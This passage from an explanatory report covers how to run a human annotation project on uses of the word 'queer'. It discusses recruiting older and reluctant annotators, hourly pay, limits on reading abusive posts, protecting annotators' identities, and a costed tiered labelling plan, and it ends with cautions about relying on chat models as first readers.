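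Opinions about harm should come from LGBTQ people, including those who are harder to reach. Projects that recruit through universities and networks of AI researchers mostly find young people who are comfortable with the word. Even Kurrek's group, which ranged from 19 to 65, had an average age of under 27. A project about "queer" also needs people in their sixties and seventies, and people who dislike the word. It could recruit them through older people's groups, helplines and local associations. This is an inference from gaps in earlier studies, as nobody seems to have tested how much such recruitment would change the labels.

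Recruiting annotators with experience of a topic may change the ratings less than one would expect. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) had 104 people rate 30 ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. People with direct experience of the topic found the posts more relevant to themselves, but their ratings of harm did not differ significantly from other people's. When annotators first had a short conversation with a chatbot about their own lives, the average harm rating rose from 2.78 to 3.12 on a five-point scale, and agreement between annotators fell. Munir and colleagues think the conversation brought relevant experience to mind, though they acknowledge that participants may also have given the answers they thought were wanted.

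The posts contained no slurs, so the result may not carry over to "queer". It is still a good reason to put detailed questions about people's backgrounds after the labelling, or at least to ask everyone at the same point.

Pay should be by the hour and include training and breaks. Annotators in the IYKYK study received a $45 gift card for 100 posts. Someone who spent one minute on each post earned $27 an hour, and someone who took three minutes earned $9, so the most careful annotators earned the least per hour. *Directed Social Regard* (2026) describes a project that hired four temporary workers at $15 an hour for about 20 hours a week. Munir and colleagues paid between 15 and 20 Canadian dollars an hour.

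### Caring for people who read abuse

Most posts with "queer" are probably harmless, but a useful dataset has to include many that aren't, so LGBTQ annotators will read insults aimed at themselves. Kirk, Birhane and colleagues (2022), in *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*, recommend telling people about the risks beforehand, talking to them regularly, limiting how much they read, and having psychological support available. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) also recommends giving them a clear way to opt out and spreading difficult posts across a team.

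Limits on how much annotators read vary widely. *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024) repeats advice to stop after three hours a day. At 90 seconds a post, that allows 120 posts a day, or 600 in a working week. The project described in *HarmPot* (2024) limited its annotators to 200 texts a week, arranged counselling, and held a compulsory weekly meeting where they could complain about what they had read. Neither limit seems to come from an experiment. The lower one is a safer starting point, and a project can ask its annotators whether it suits them.

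Softening the text is less promising. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested software that hid the targets of hateful comments and paraphrased the offensive parts. Many of the 80 participants described it as a buffer, but those who used it were no less tired or upset afterwards than those who read the originals. Such software would also defeat the purpose of annotating "queer", because annotators can't judge how a writer uses a word they can't see.

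### Protecting the annotators' identities

A project that recruits LGBTQ annotators ends up with a list of LGBTQ people that includes their email addresses and payment details. The project should store contact details separately from the labels, identify annotators in the data by random codes, and delete the contact details once everyone has been paid and the details are no longer needed. Chance and colleagues gave only the project's leaders access to the raw data and promised to delete it when the project ended.

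Questions about annotators' backgrounds should be optional. *GENDIS* (2026), which labelled comments about gender from India, Kenya and Nigeria, did not require annotators to disclose their own experiences of gender-based harm. It reported sensitive traits only in aggregate because each country's panel was small. With 20 annotators, a row that describes a 68-year-old nonbinary person from Leeds identifies that person even without a name.

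*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) urges researchers to publish each annotator's labels, preferably anonymously, and to include background information about annotators where they can do so responsibly. *P1SCO* (2026) also recommends openness about who the annotators were. Many hate speech datasets lack such information, so readers can't check whether older and younger LGBTQ people disagreed about a post.

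A workable compromise is to publish every individual answer under a random code, and ages and identities only as totals for the whole panel. Researchers who need to connect the two could apply for access and sign an agreement not to identify anyone. Annotators have to consent to this before they start. Kurrek and her colleagues collected detailed background information but had ethical clearance to use it only for choosing annotators and forming pairs, so even with tens of thousands of labels they could not examine whether gay annotators judged the f-word differently from straight ones.

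### What it would cost

This kind of annotation is expensive. Suppose five people fill in the form for each of 10,000 posts, taking 90 seconds per form and earning $15 an hour. The work takes 1,250 hours and costs $18,750, before training, counselling and management. If three people instead spent ten seconds each on a yes/no answer for every post, the work would take about 83 hours and cost $1,250. A company might reasonably object to paying 15 times as much for labels that are harder to use.

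An annotation project could get most of the benefit at lower cost, because not every post needs five readers. One trained person answers only the first question on the form for every post and records how sure they are. They set a post aside if they are sure it is identity use or the old sense "odd". Five people then complete the full form for all the other posts and for a random 5 per cent of those set aside.

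| Step | Posts | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person answers the first question, 15 seconds each | 10,000 | 42 | $625 |
| Five people fill in the full form | 2,000 | 250 | $3,750 |
| Five people check a sample of the rest | 400 | 50 | $750 |
| Total | | 342 | $5,125 |

This is a little over a quarter of the full price, if the first reader sets aside 80 per cent of the posts, which is a guess. Posts that look derogatory must go to the full panel, because the parody forum showed how easily a single comment by a transgender person can be mistaken for abuse. Mentions should go there too, since Kurrek's annotators disagreed about more than a third of the category that contained them. They also disagreed about nearly a third of the homonyms, so even posts that look easy need the random check. If it finds many mistakes, the company has to send more posts to the full panel.

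A chat model would be cheaper still, and the best models of late 2026 may be good enough for the first reading. The company would have to check the model's answers against people's before relying on it, because the mostly older models that Chance and Chang tested agreed poorly with members of the targeted groups. Asking one model five times would not replace the panel either. When Chance and Chang ran each model three times on the same post, Llama 3 and two others gave essentially identical explanations every time, so five matching answers from such a model would still amount to only one opinion.
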